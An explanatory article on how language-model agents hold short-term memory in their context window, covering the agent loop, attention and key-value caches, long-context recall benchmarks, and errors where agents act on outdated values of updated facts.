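# Short-term memory in AI agents built on language models

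## What an agent's short-term memory consists of

An AI agent built on a language model carries out a task in steps. At each step, the model takes in a text and produces more text, which may be an answer or a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again. Coding assistants and web-browsing agents both work this way. The agent's short-term memory is the information it has about its current task: its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Nearly all of this is plain text, and the model processes it again at every step.

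### The agent loop

A language model keeps no record between calls. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as "stateless". Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary call doesn't change them. For an agent to continue a task, the harness has to resend the history with each call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds up its prompt. The harness starts with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies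 with a message for the user.

The text that the model receives at step $t$ is then

$$C_t = (p,\ a_1, o_1,\ a_2, o_2,\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the initial prompt, each $a_i$ is an action (with any reasoning that the harness keeps beside it) and each $o_i$ is the observation that came back. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on $C_t$. Apart from the weights, the model has nothing else to draw on.

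Suppose a user asks an agent to raise a timeout in a file, settings.py, to 30 seconds and then run the tests.

| Call | Text the model receives | Action it produces | Observation the harness appends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p$ | $a_1$: read settings.py | $o_1$: the file's contents, with "timeout = 10" |
| 2 | $p, a_1, o_1$ | $a_2$: replace 10 with 30 | $o_2$: "edit applied" |
| 3 | $p, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2$ | $a_3$: run the tests | $o_3$: one test fails |

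At the first call, the model has the file's name but not its contents. By the third, the context holds the full old contents, a request to change them and a two-word confirmation, but no observation shows the edited file. The line "timeout = 10" is still in the context, and the model can work out the current value only by combining that line with the later edit. A fourth call, to deal with the failing test, would still have the old contents and the edit in its context, with $o_3$ at the end.

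The context window is the largest number of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) that a model can handle in one call. Bolin points out that both input and output count towards this limit. The starting prompt already takes up some of the window. In 0xkato's *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, a programmer pointed Codex at a local server that recorded every request and returned canned replies. A 16-character prompt asking for a one-word answer produced a request of 42,980 bytes, or roughly 9,435 tokens by a local estimate. The user's message accounted for about 25 of those tokens.

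The same recordings include a small bug fix in which the request grew from 44,189 bytes to 52,389 over nine actions. The growth was modest partly because the canned replies contained no real reasoning. But the harness sent the history with every request, so the ten requests add up to about 483,000 bytes, roughly nine times the size of the final one. As Bolin concedes, the amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to a stored earlier response instead, which Codex did not use at the time of his post. This would reduce network traffic, but the model would still need the history as input.

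Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one so that the provider can reuse the computation it has already done for that prefix. Revising earlier messages would break the prefix, so when the working directory changes mid-session, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place.

### Four things that go by the name of memory

People who write about agents use "memory" to mean at least four different things, and some of their apparent disagreements are only differences in what they mean by the word.

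An agent's short-term memory consists of the text in its context window. Strictly, "context window" means the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, but people also use it for the text itself. Anything in that text can directly affect the agent's next action, while a fact stored only on disk must first be brought in by a tool call. In 0xkato's tests, listing a directory added the file names to later requests, but the files' contents appeared only after the agent had read them.

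Short-term memory can also include the agent's written reasoning. Many agents write about what to do before each action, a pattern that *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on agent architecture, credits to an earlier system named ReAct. If the harness keeps this text in the history, the model receives it again at every later step. Unlike an observation, the text comes from the agent itself, so it can include unsupported claims. If the agent edits a timeout and writes "the timeout is now 30, and nothing else depends on it", the edit supports the first claim, but the second may have no support and still appears in the context in the same form as everything else. Codex sends past reasoning back in encrypted form with a readable summary, so a person who inspects the requests can't read everything the model receives.

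The harness also has its own variables, such as the current directory, the permissions in force, a count of tokens used, and the full output of a command. The model receives only what the harness writes into the prompt. When a command in 0xkato's tests returned 10,000 lines, the harness passed on only the beginning and the end. Sumers and colleagues define "working memory" broadly enough to include information the model doesn't receive. It is a data structure that persists across calls, and the harness builds each prompt from part of it.

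Finally, some stores outlast the task, such as databases of past sessions, files of notes and standing project instructions. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "LLM agent memory" for a repository outside the model, and treats what the agent retrieves from it at a given step as a separate item. By that definition, the running context is hardly memory. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a looser view that seems closer to how harnesses work. On this view, the same container can have short-term or long-term effects, depending on when the agent writes to it and reads from it. For example, a notes file is short-term memory when an agent writes it at step 5 and reopens it at step 50, and long-term memory if another session opens it the next week.

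### Observations and the state behind them

An agent never sees the whole of the world it acts on. Decision theory has a standard model for this situation, the partially observable Markov decision process, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies to language-model agents. In this model, an action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ that reflects only part of the result. In the paper's example, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time, and otherwise a network delay or a system error leaves them on.

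Since the agent can't observe the state, it needs a belief about it. In decision theory a belief is a probability for every possible state, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update it. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ before action $a_t$, and $Z(o_t \mid s', a_t)$ is the chance of observing $o_t$ when the action has left the world in state $s'$, then

$$b_{t+1}(s') \ \propto\ Z(o_t \mid s', a_t)\ \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$

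The sum predicts the state of the world after the action, and the factor in front updates that prediction using the observation. In the lights example, if the lights are certainly on at first, the prediction after the command is 0.9 for off and 0.1 for on. Suppose the system always replies "OK" after a success and does so half the time after a failure. If it replies "OK", the probability that the lights are off rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. If the system replies "OK" whatever happens, the reply carries no information and the probability stays at 0.9. Similarly, the "edit applied" message in the trace above is evidence that the edit succeeded only to the extent that the editing tool reports its failures.

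A language-model agent holds no such distribution unless somebody builds one for it. Lin and colleagues describe a belief state that the agent maintains and updates, but their formulas leave the update function unspecified, and they use the belief state to classify errors, not as a finding about what goes on inside a model. The loop instead carries forward $C_t$, a list of what the agent has done and received.

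The list is better in one respect, because an agent with the whole history has lost nothing that the belief would have contained. The belief is a function of the starting assumptions and that history. But an explicit belief carries forward the result of all past updates, whereas the model must infer the current state from the raw record at every call. It may do this well at one step and badly at the next, even with the same evidence.

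### Where the term "working memory" comes from

The psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram coined the phrase "working memory" in 1960, when theories likening the mind to a computer were current, and the phrase is now applied to software. Baddeley and Hitch made it famous with their 1974 theory. According to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024), Baddeley and Hitch began by asking what short-term memory is for. One neuropsychological patient had a severely reduced memory span but no obvious general trouble with thinking. To imitate his condition, they had healthy adults hold irrelevant material in mind while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists. A load that filled short-term memory impaired performance moderately, and a small load impaired it little or not at all. They concluded that the short-term store was only part of a larger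 system, and they added a limited-capacity "central executive" that directs attention.

In Nelson Cowan's later account, as described in *Working Memory From the Psychological and Neurosciences Perspectives*, part of long-term memory is active at any moment, and working memory is the smaller portion of that active part that a person is attending to. Researchers dispute how much this account differs from the Baddeley and Hitch model. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* finds close parallels between that model and much of what Cowan says.

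The idea came to language-model agents from older AI programs. Soar, a long-running project to build a general architecture for thinking, had a working memory for recent perceptions, goals and intermediate results, with separate long-term stores for facts, past episodes and skills. Sumers and colleagues kept this division in their framework, CoALA, which *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes as the standard reference for agent memory. A later paper, *MAPLE*, describes CoALA's working memory as "current context", which leaves out the harness variables that CoALA includes. The omission matters whenever the harness has information that the model lacks.

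An agent's short-term memory differs from a person's in several ways, including its size and how it loses information. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts the capacity of human short-term memory at about four chunks (meaningful units such as familiar words) and its duration at 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal. Codex sends thousands of tokens before it has done anything. Psychologists agree that people quickly forget unrehearsed material, but they still argue about whether time itself causes the loss, and Hitch and colleagues regard the question as open. By contrast, text in a context window stays unchanged until the harness shortens or removes it, and 0xkato found that Codex did not merge repeated output.

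*The Missing Knowledge Layer* criticises CoALA for applying the same rules of persistence to facts and experiences in long-term memory, arguing that newer evidence should replace a fact, while an experience should fade. A plain running history is cruder than either rule because it has no way to replace anything, so a corrected value is added after the old one, which remains.

There is also no obvious central executive. Fixed software determines much of what enters the context, and the model's choice of tools determines the rest. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the psychological vocabulary, describing working memory as a gate on what enters and stays in the active context. According to the survey, developers increasingly train this gate by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, instead of writing its rules by hand.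 Some systems may therefore come to have a central executive. In the basic loop, though, nothing filters the history for relevance before the model receives it. Cowan's distinction between what is accessible and what has a person's attention is probably the most useful psychological idea here, because a sentence can be in the context without influencing the action.

### Three ways this memory goes wrong

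Sometimes the text no longer contains information the agent once had, because the harness cut a long output or replaced older history with a summary (compaction). For example, if the harness cut the middle of a 10,000-line log and the name of the failing test was there, the agent may have to run the tests again to find it.

In other cases the information is in the context but the model does not use it. Suppose the user's first message also said to leave the retry settings alone. The harness sends that sentence with every call, as part of $p$, but at step 40 the agent changes the retry settings anyway. A larger context window would not help, and might make the problem worse by surrounding the sentence with more text.

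Information in the context can also be out of date. After the agent edits the file, the old contents in $o_1$ are no longer correct, but the context contains a record of the change. If a colleague edits the file from another machine, the context contains no sign of the change, so even an agent that uses its context well will consistently act on the old contents. Luo and colleagues note that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because it can be wrong and still look highly relevant to the question.

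An agent that writes to the wrong directory may have lost the right path from its context, failed to use it, or followed a path that was correct an hour earlier. The action alone doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, an investigator checks whether the text the model received just before the action contained the needed fact, and whether checking the environment again would have returned the same information. These failures can also occur together. If a summary keeps the file as the agent first read it but omits the record of a later edit, the context contains the outdated value without the new one, and nothing in it indicates either problem.

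## How a model recalls what is in its context window

A fact in the context can influence the agent's next action only if the model carries information from the tokens that state the fact to the position where it is producing a new token. Most current models do this with a mechanism called attention. How well it works depends on the model's design, the length of the context and what the task requires.

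### Attention, step by step

The model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the context, and each layer revises these vectors. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, describes attention's output as a weighted sum of "values", where each value's weight depends on how well a "query" matches that value's "key".

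First, the layer multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three matrices fixed in training, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The score is their dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (2023) gives the formula for one position, which for a text-generating model becomes

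$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets the tendency of longer vectors to produce larger scores. The second expression is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose there are three positions, $d = 4$, and the query at position 3 is (2, 0, 1, 0).

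| Position | Key | Score | Score / 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

The output is the weighted sum of the last column, about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from position 1, and the rest comes from the other two positions. A real model runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, so a model can find a file name in one place and then use it to match a line elsewhere.

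The softmax also suggests one reason why recall might weaken as the context gets longer. If one of $n$ positions has a scaled score of 10 and all the others have 0, its weight is $e^{10}/(e^{10} + n - 1)$, which is 0.96 for 1,000 positions, 0.18 for 100,000 and 0.02 for a million. The gap in scores would have to grow with the logarithm of $n$ to keep this weight steady. A near-match lowers the weight more than any single irrelevant token does, since a position with a score of 9 would get 37% as much weight as the correct one. These scores are made up, and a trained model can produce larger gaps, so the actual loss of recall has to be measured.

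### The key-value cache

A position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so adding text at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in a key-value cache. For each new token, it computes one new query, key and value per head and compares the query with all the stored keys. A provider can reuse the cache when Codex sends an old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one. Changing an early token would alter the keys and values after it, so the model would have to compute them again.

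The cache grows in proportion to the length of the context. In a model with 64 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, each token needs $2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 262{,}144$ bytes, where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. A context of 100,000 tokens then takes about 26 gigabytes, and a million tokens takes about 262 gigabytes. The work of comparing queries with keys also grows, linearly with context length for each new token and with the square of the length for a whole prompt. The cache adds no information, since the model could rebuild it from the text.

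### How position enters

The formula above has no term for order, so within one layer, shuffling the earlier keys together with their values would leave the sum unchanged. A model needs another way to distinguish "move A to B" from "move B to A". The original transformer added a vector to each input that depended on the input's position.

Many newer models use rotary encoding instead. The model treats the entries of each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If it rotates a query at position $i$ by $i\theta$ and a key at position $j$ by $j\theta$, their dot product depends on the difference between the angles, $(i-j)\theta$, and therefore on the distance between the two positions. The value of $\theta$ varies from pair to pair, which lets the model represent both short and long distances.

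A model trained on short texts has never processed the angles that very long distances produce. Developers can rescale the angles to extend the window, often with some further training. Chroma, a database company, used one such method, YaRN, to extend the window of Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens for a test of long contexts. A model with an extended window accepts longer input but may not use it well.

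### Designs that keep less than everything

Some models save memory by limiting attention to a recent window of, for example, 4,096 tokens. The cache stops growing once the window is full, because the software can discard older keys and values. Information can still travel further by passing from position to position through the layers, in principle across about 131,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers. But the model can no longer compare a new token directly with positions outside the window. It can use only what the positions in between carried forward, and they did so before the model had processed any later question. A 40-character identifier is unlikely to survive this process, though a general theme may.

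Linear attention goes further and compresses the whole past into a state of fixed size. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a product of two separate functions, $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$. The query then comes out of the sum, and the model needs only a running total:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\, v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{out}_i \propto \phi(q_i)^{\top} S_i$$

Here $S$ is a table of numbers whose size is the same after a hundred tokens as after a million, so stored entries can interfere with one another. Suppose that (after applying $\phi$) the model stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0) and 30 under (0, 1). The state is (10, 30), and reading it with either key returns the right value. If the model then adds 50 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (40, 70), and reading with (1, 0) returns 40 instead of 10. (The example omits the normalising factor, which would change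 the numbers but not remove the mixing.) A state with $d$ rows can keep at most $d$ keys completely separate. Later designs use the space better by letting old entries fade or by subtracting an old entry before writing a new one, but the space is still limited.

Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and keep a fixed-size state in the rest. If one layer in four uses full attention, the growing part of the cache is about a quarter of the usual size, and those layers can still match a query against every earlier token. Exact recall of old material then depends mostly on them. Alternating windowed and full-attention layers is a similar compromise. The full-attention layers matter a great deal for agents, which often have to copy a path or an identifier exactly as it appeared 50 steps earlier.

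### Early measurements of the decline

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They reported that models did best when the document was near the beginning or end of the set and worse when it was in the middle. The paper became the standard reference for position effects, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

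Developers more often used the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a target sentence at a chosen depth in a long body of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact in that sentence (*You don't need long context*, 2026). The same paper describes RULER, a broader set of thirteen synthetic tasks. Eight are variants of needle retrieval, and the others include following variables through the text and answering questions that combine several facts. According to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026), RULER showed in 2024 that the effective context length of most models rarely exceeded half the claimed length.

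Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Claude 4 series, at eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Performance fell with length in every experiment. Only the amount of surrounding text changed, while the question and the needle stayed the same, so a harder question could not explain the decline. Performance fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The report cites an example of low similarity from an earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, in which the question is who has been to Helsinki and the needle is only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.

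Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences similar to the needle that don't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a college professor's advice. A single distractor lowered scores and four lowered them further, with larger drops in longer inputs. Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

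Chroma had a commercial interest in this result because it sells a database for retrieving selected pieces of text, an alternative to putting everything in the prompt. It did publish the code. It also found that the position of the needle made no notable difference, so on this simple task the dip previously seen in recall for text in the middle of the context had apparently gone by 2025. But Liu and colleagues' models had to pick the right document from a set of similar ones, and Chroma's position test did not reproduce that difficulty.

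### Finding one item in a million tokens

By June 2026 the plain needle test was "largely saturated" (*Beyond Reward Engineering*, 2026). Developers now often report scores on MRCR v2 with eight needles. This test fills the context with a long conversation that contains eight very similar requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. An agent faces much the same problem when it has run a test suite eight times and needs the output of the third run. In both cases the model must distinguish one item from seven near-copies and keep track of their order.

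The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported a jump in scores on this test between two Claude models. R&D World took the scores for Gemini 3 Pro from Google's own evaluation card. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compared models from several companies, and allthings.how listed figures for two versions of Claude Opus. The newest scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026. The table lists the models roughly in order of release.

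| Model | Score at a shorter length | Score at or near 1M tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128K | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256K | 78.3% | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512K–1M) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256K | 32.2% | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
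| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The Decoder gives 76% for Opus 4.6 while allthings.how gives 78.3%, some scores cover a range of lengths, and OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 18.5% and 96.3%. If OpenAI's own measurements are accurate, a large decline on this kind of lookup is no longer common to all models with million-token windows.

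A newer version of a model can be worse at recall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below its predecessor at both lengths, even though it did better on coding tests. People outside the companies can't tell from these scores whether attention design, training or something else caused the difference.

### Combining facts

GraphWalks requires the model to use many parts of the context together. The tester fills the context with a directed graph, written as a list of links between nodes with random-looking names. In the "parents" version, the model must list every node that links to a given one. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, it must start at one node and find all the nodes a certain number of links away, so each lookup depends on the results of the one before. The score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed.

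Anthropic published these scores in June 2026, in the system card (a report on capabilities and safety) for Claude Mythos 5:

| Model | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M | BFS, 256K | BFS, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 scores about 2 points lower on parents at the longer length than at the shorter one, and about 12 points lower on BFS. The longer context also contains a larger graph, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of a harder problem, as Chroma pointed out about this test. The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between lengths, because Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and clarified the BFS prompt, whereas the GPT-5.5 figures are the ones OpenAI reported.

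Questions in ordinary language show a similar pattern. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared questions that need one piece of evidence from the text with questions that need two. When one piece was enough, the best model, from the Gemini 3 family, answered every question correctly and cited the right evidence at all lengths up to a million characters (perhaps 250,000 tokens). GPT-4.1 fell to 81% at the longest length. Questions that needed two pieces were clearly harder, even for models that did very well with one. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on easier tasks of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but their scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder in ways other than length.

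Qin and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty of questions about long texts. They collected 6,550 questions on natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and located the evidence for each answer. One measure, "scope", is the evidence's share of the context. A second, "dispersion", is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. The third, "reasoning depth", is the longest chain of dependent steps. For example, finding the release years of two films counts as one step, because neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the years is a second step.

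For example, suppose a context of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, and the distance from the start of the first to the end of the second is 50,000 tokens. Scope is 1%, and dispersion is 49,000/99,000, or about 0.49. If the passages were side by side, dispersion would be zero and scope would still be 1%.

Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers estimated how the score changes when one of these properties moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a task while the others stay fixed. A longer context lowered the score by 1.66 percentage points, greater scope by 2.14, deeper reasoning by 1.60 and wider dispersion by 1.10. A longer context also lowered the score more when the evidence was scattered (2.01 points) than when it was close together (1.13 points).

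Qin and colleagues call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, which seems too strong for a drop of two points. Scores differed more when scope and dispersion were considered together. Models scored 3.6 points above their average for the task on questions low in both, and 2.9 points below it on questions high in both. Two models that independently mapped out the reasoning agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of the questions, so the depth measure is unreliable. The results support the view that length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. But the study is observational, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that scattering the same evidence would cause a given model to fail.

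### The advertised window and the reliable length

How much of its advertised window a model can use reliably depends on the task and how many errors the user can tolerate. Suppose a developer requires a score of 80 on MRCR v2. In the figures above, Gemini 3 Pro falls short even at 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 passes at 256,000 but not at a million, and GPT-6 Astra passes at every length reported. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 would reach 80 on the parents task but narrowly miss it on BFS, so a model's reliable length can differ between tasks.

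Published curves can also hide a decline in recall because they stop at the edge of the model's window. *Long Context Benchmarks* describes first thinking GPT-5.2 almost unbeatable because of its near-perfect needle scores, then noticing that its window ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline beyond that point became visible only with GPT-5.4, which has a larger window.

The old results on finding a single, clearly worded fact are largely out of date because newer models do better, and the best can now pick one item out of several near-copies. The strongest evidence that recall still declines as the context gets longer comes from tasks where one lookup depends on another. The models tested were released before Astra, and the only long-context scores in OpenAI's announcement are for MRCR, so it is unclear whether Astra's recall also declines on these tasks.

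These tests also give the model one fixed text and ask for an answer, whereas an agent can open a file again. The long-context part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results only for ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Each attempt continues from the code the previous one left, with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after the first attempt and 93% after the fifth. Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context coding, and it is closer to real work than a graph of random names. But an agent that forgets a detail can look it up again or discover the mistake when it runs its code, so a high score doesn't show that the model recalled the detail from its context.

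## When the context holds several values of the same fact

Suppose a customer gives an agent a delivery address and then changes it three times during a long conversation, from 12 Elm Street to 40 Mill Lane, then to 7 Station Road, then to 3 Harbour View. When the agent books the courier, all four addresses are in its context. If it sends the parcel to Station Road, it has made an old-value error, which means it has acted on an earlier value of a fact although a later value is also in the context. The current address is still in the context, so this isn't forgetting in the usual sense. The mistake is hard to spot because the customer did give the Station Road address.

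*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these errors, which it calls "stale binding". A binding is the pairing of a variable, such as the address, with a value. In the paper's benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), a program fixes every correct answer in advance and records all the earlier values. It can therefore classify each wrong answer as an old value of the right variable, a value of some other variable, or neither.

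### Interference from repeated updates

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older memories interfere with newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a classic test of it for language models. They gave each model a stream of updates to 46 keys, categories such as "visual art" or "landform", and then asked for the latest value of every key. Each key received between 3 and 400 values, and the updates were in random order except that no key changed twice in a row. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models.

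More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream fixed and varied only how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but its accuracy fell below 5% with all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures. The number of old values per key didn't change either, though, so the result is stronger evidence that answering many questions at once is hard than that old values interfere.

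Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a key improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the assistant appeared to have already reported the current values, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it did at 30 to 45 without it. Step-by-step reasoning helped in only one of four comparisons.

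These tests ended in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, that asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 25% with 300 values per key, and every model did better overall on first values than on latest ones.

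The averages hide large differences between models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus got 170 for latest values, GPT-5 got 99, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both got exactly 22.0. A model would get that score if it made no mistakes with three values per key and got everything wrong with ten or more. A collapse this sudden may come from something in the set-up, such as a limit on output, since it doesn't look like gradual interference.

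### Old values with the length held fixed

Guo and colleagues used a simpler task with a better control. A program assigns new values to one variable again and again, fills the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines, and asks for the current value. Prompts of the same length without the repeated assignments show how much of the difficulty comes from length. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered all of these controls correctly. Its accuracy on the prompts with old values was much lower:

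| Old values in the prompt | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Longer prompts made the problem worse, but only when there were old values to confuse with the current one. The model gave 333 wrong answers across the tests with two, four and eight old values, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable. The other two were also values that appeared in the prompt, so the model never invented one.

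The rates depend heavily on the task. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested the same Qwen model on short prompts about one attribute of one person, such as their mood or occupation. The model scored at least 96% with up to 32 updates and 81% with 64, far better than in the table above. Compressing its weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, lowered the score with 64 updates from 81% to 68%. All three small models in this study declined as updates accumulated, so the effect replicates, but developers can infer little about the failure rate in one format from the rate in another.

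Results also differ on which old value the model returns. When Qwen returned an old value in the overwrite task with eight old values, it returned the most recent one 44% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from random choice. Chattaraj and Raj found that wrong answers came mostly from early in the sequence when there were few updates, and from around the middle when there were many. Wang and Sun found that wrong answers came from close to the latest value under light interference and from further back under heavy interference. The three tests differ in the number of keys, the kind of value and the way updates alternate, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

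Multiple-choice tests can hide the problem altogether. On questions about changing preferences from another benchmark, ICF-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% when it wrote its own answer and 71% when it chose from a list. But 82% of its mistakes in the first format were old preferences, compared with 29% in the second. (A language model classified many of the written answers, so the 82% is less certain than it looks.)

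### Mentioning the old value again

People often mention a fact's old value after it has changed. A customer might say, for example, that the parcel sent to Station Road last month arrived late. To test the effect of such remarks, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences for meals, music or ways of learning. In half of them, the user says shortly before the question that they are "still thinking about" an old choice. With this remark, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value 85% of the time, compared with 14.5% without it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 19% and 2%.

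The remark is ambiguous, though, since a user who is still thinking about a vegan diet may want to return to it. When the researchers reworded it to say that the old choice was no longer current, Qwen's rate dropped from 85% to 25.5% and GPT-4o's dropped to zero. Much of the original effect therefore came from a reasonable misreading of the remark. Qwen did slightly worse when the question included a sentence explaining that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates.

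The cleanest test changed only the position of the clearly outdated remark. Qwen gave the old value 14.8% of the time when the remark came 20–32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came 2–8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. On a more varied set of dialogues, moving the remark closer raised Qwen's rate by only 6 percentage points and didn't raise Llama-3.1-8B's at all. Sensitivity to position seems to be a weakness of certain small models on certain tasks.

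Including a fact's old value can make a model less accurate, even when the context correctly says which value is current. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) compares two ways of presenting the same 130 facts to a model that has to give the current value. With only the current values in the context, accuracy was 95.4% and the model gave one old value. When the context said that each value "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6% and the model gave 19 old values. If an agent's later steps need only the current address, it is safer to leave earlier addresses out of its notes.

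### How the strongest models do

The strongest models that Guo and colleagues tested no longer fail when a value is simply overwritten. In one set of 36 scenarios, an identifier changed 256 times before the model had to report it. GPT-4o returned an old identifier in 32 of them, even with a sentence of reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro returned an old identifier in two. GPT-5's middling score in the study by Chattaraj and Raj does not necessarily contradict this result, because their test interleaved updates to 46 keys, while Guo and colleagues asked about a single field.

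Leading models could also use updated facts to make decisions. Four reasoning models booked venues or scheduled meetings after a series of changes to the requirements, some of which withdrew earlier ones. With the full history in the context, each chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining cases failed because of formatting problems, provider errors or answers cut short, and no readable answer was wrong.

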